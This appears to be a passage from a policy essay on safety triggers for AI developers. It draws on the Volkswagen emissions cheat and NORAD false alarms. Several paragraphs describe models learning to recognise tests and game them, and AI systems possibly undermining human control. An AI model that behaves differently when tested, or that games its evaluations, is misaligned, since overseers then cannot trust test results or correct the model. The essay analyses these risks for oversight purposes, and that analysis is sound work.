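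A company can also design a product to cheat a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions while driving. AI developers may do something similar without meaning to, because training a model to behave well can also teach it to recognise tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the tests of their behaviour.

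Developers may revise thresholds as their models approach them. The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which dropped the company's promise to pause. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updates to two thresholds. Some rewording is necessary, since a vague threshold is easy to argue around. Developers could show the effect of a rewording by applying both the old and new wording to their latest model and publishing both results.

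Finally, an outsider can set off a trigger deliberately. In April 2017, someone activated all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens shortly before midnight. They sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, and thousands of people called 911. An attacker who knew what triggers an automatic shutdown could set it off to disable a hospital's AI system. A rival could look for a flaw in a competitor's model just before its release in order to set off a trigger. Keeping the exact trigger secret would make this harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether the developer obeyed it. It would be better to publish the rule and keep the monitoring details private.

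### When not knowing is the trigger

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 acted because they could not rule out a danger. A rule that requires action in such cases removes the incentive to test poorly, because uncertainty is enough to trigger it. It also deals with cases where a model detects that it is being tested, since passing is then weak evidence that the model is safe.

The difficulty is how much evidence counts as enough. If a model behaves well in every one of n independent tests, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

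3 / n

A thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. A model that handles 10 million tasks a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. These estimates hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model can't distinguish the two.

Some dangers have no agreed test that a trigger could use. For example, Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

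In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. One mistake was counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's October review reached a similar conclusion about misbehaviour by the models. A strict rule that treated inadequate evidence as a trigger would have fired both times, and METR's best guess is that both would have been false alarms. Supporters of such a rule can reply that METR was guessing too, and that limited capabilities won't keep models safe for long.

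The rule suits permanent safeguards better than a long pause, because the developer may have no way to end the pause. For a pause, the rule needs a stated limit, such as a maximum plausible failure rate, and a list of tests that would count as evidence. The developer could then end the pause by gathering evidence, which the rule should encourage.

### Remedies and their costs

A second, independent check stopped the American false alarms from going further. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detected the missile itself, so one fault was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. After June 1980, duty officers under most conditions had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting bomber crews. Such checks take time, and a rule that requires two alarms will miss more real dangers. A sensible arrangement for AI would pause a system if either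 of two signals, such as its network traffic or its written reasoning, raised an alarm, and would require both alarms before any irreversible action.

Reversible first steps allow time for that check, but somebody has to be able to stop them. On 3 June 1980, an American command plane in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already running. Preparations can also alarm an opponent who sees them. For a developer, the main drawback is repeated interruption, so the plan should include a tested way to cancel each step.

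Scheduled reviews keep outdated thresholds from staying in force through neglect. At the current pace, a threshold that developers review only once a year could be off by a factor of ten. But reviews are easy to skip. Congress recommended quarterly reports on modernising NORAD's systems, and in 1985 its auditors at GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them. False warnings were also still occurring. Reviews also give companies a regular opportunity to weaken their rules, so the existing threshold should stay in force until reviewers approve a new one.

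An outside body could declare that a trigger has been met. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it, since each requires different judgements under great pressure. Separation would also help at an AI company, where the people who declare a danger may lose money by doing so. But using an outside body would cause delay, and that body would depend on the developer for evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it made no redactions. In the November assessment, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even an outsider with good access may have no clear answer. Cotra proposes that investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Companies will resist publishing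 evidence that would help competitors.

The easiest remedy is to record a reason whenever someone overrides a trigger. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from equipment failures, and its spokesmen could only estimate that such failures happened two or three times a year. Nobody can set a threshold well without knowing how often they happen. Written reasons would also show whether staff keep dismissing the same kind of alert, a pattern OpenAI's staff might have noticed in the summer of 2026.

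Staff might spend the crisis filling in forms, or let a bad trigger take effect because overriding it would look worse on the record. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Software could save the alert and the decision automatically, and the person on duty could add the reason within the hour.
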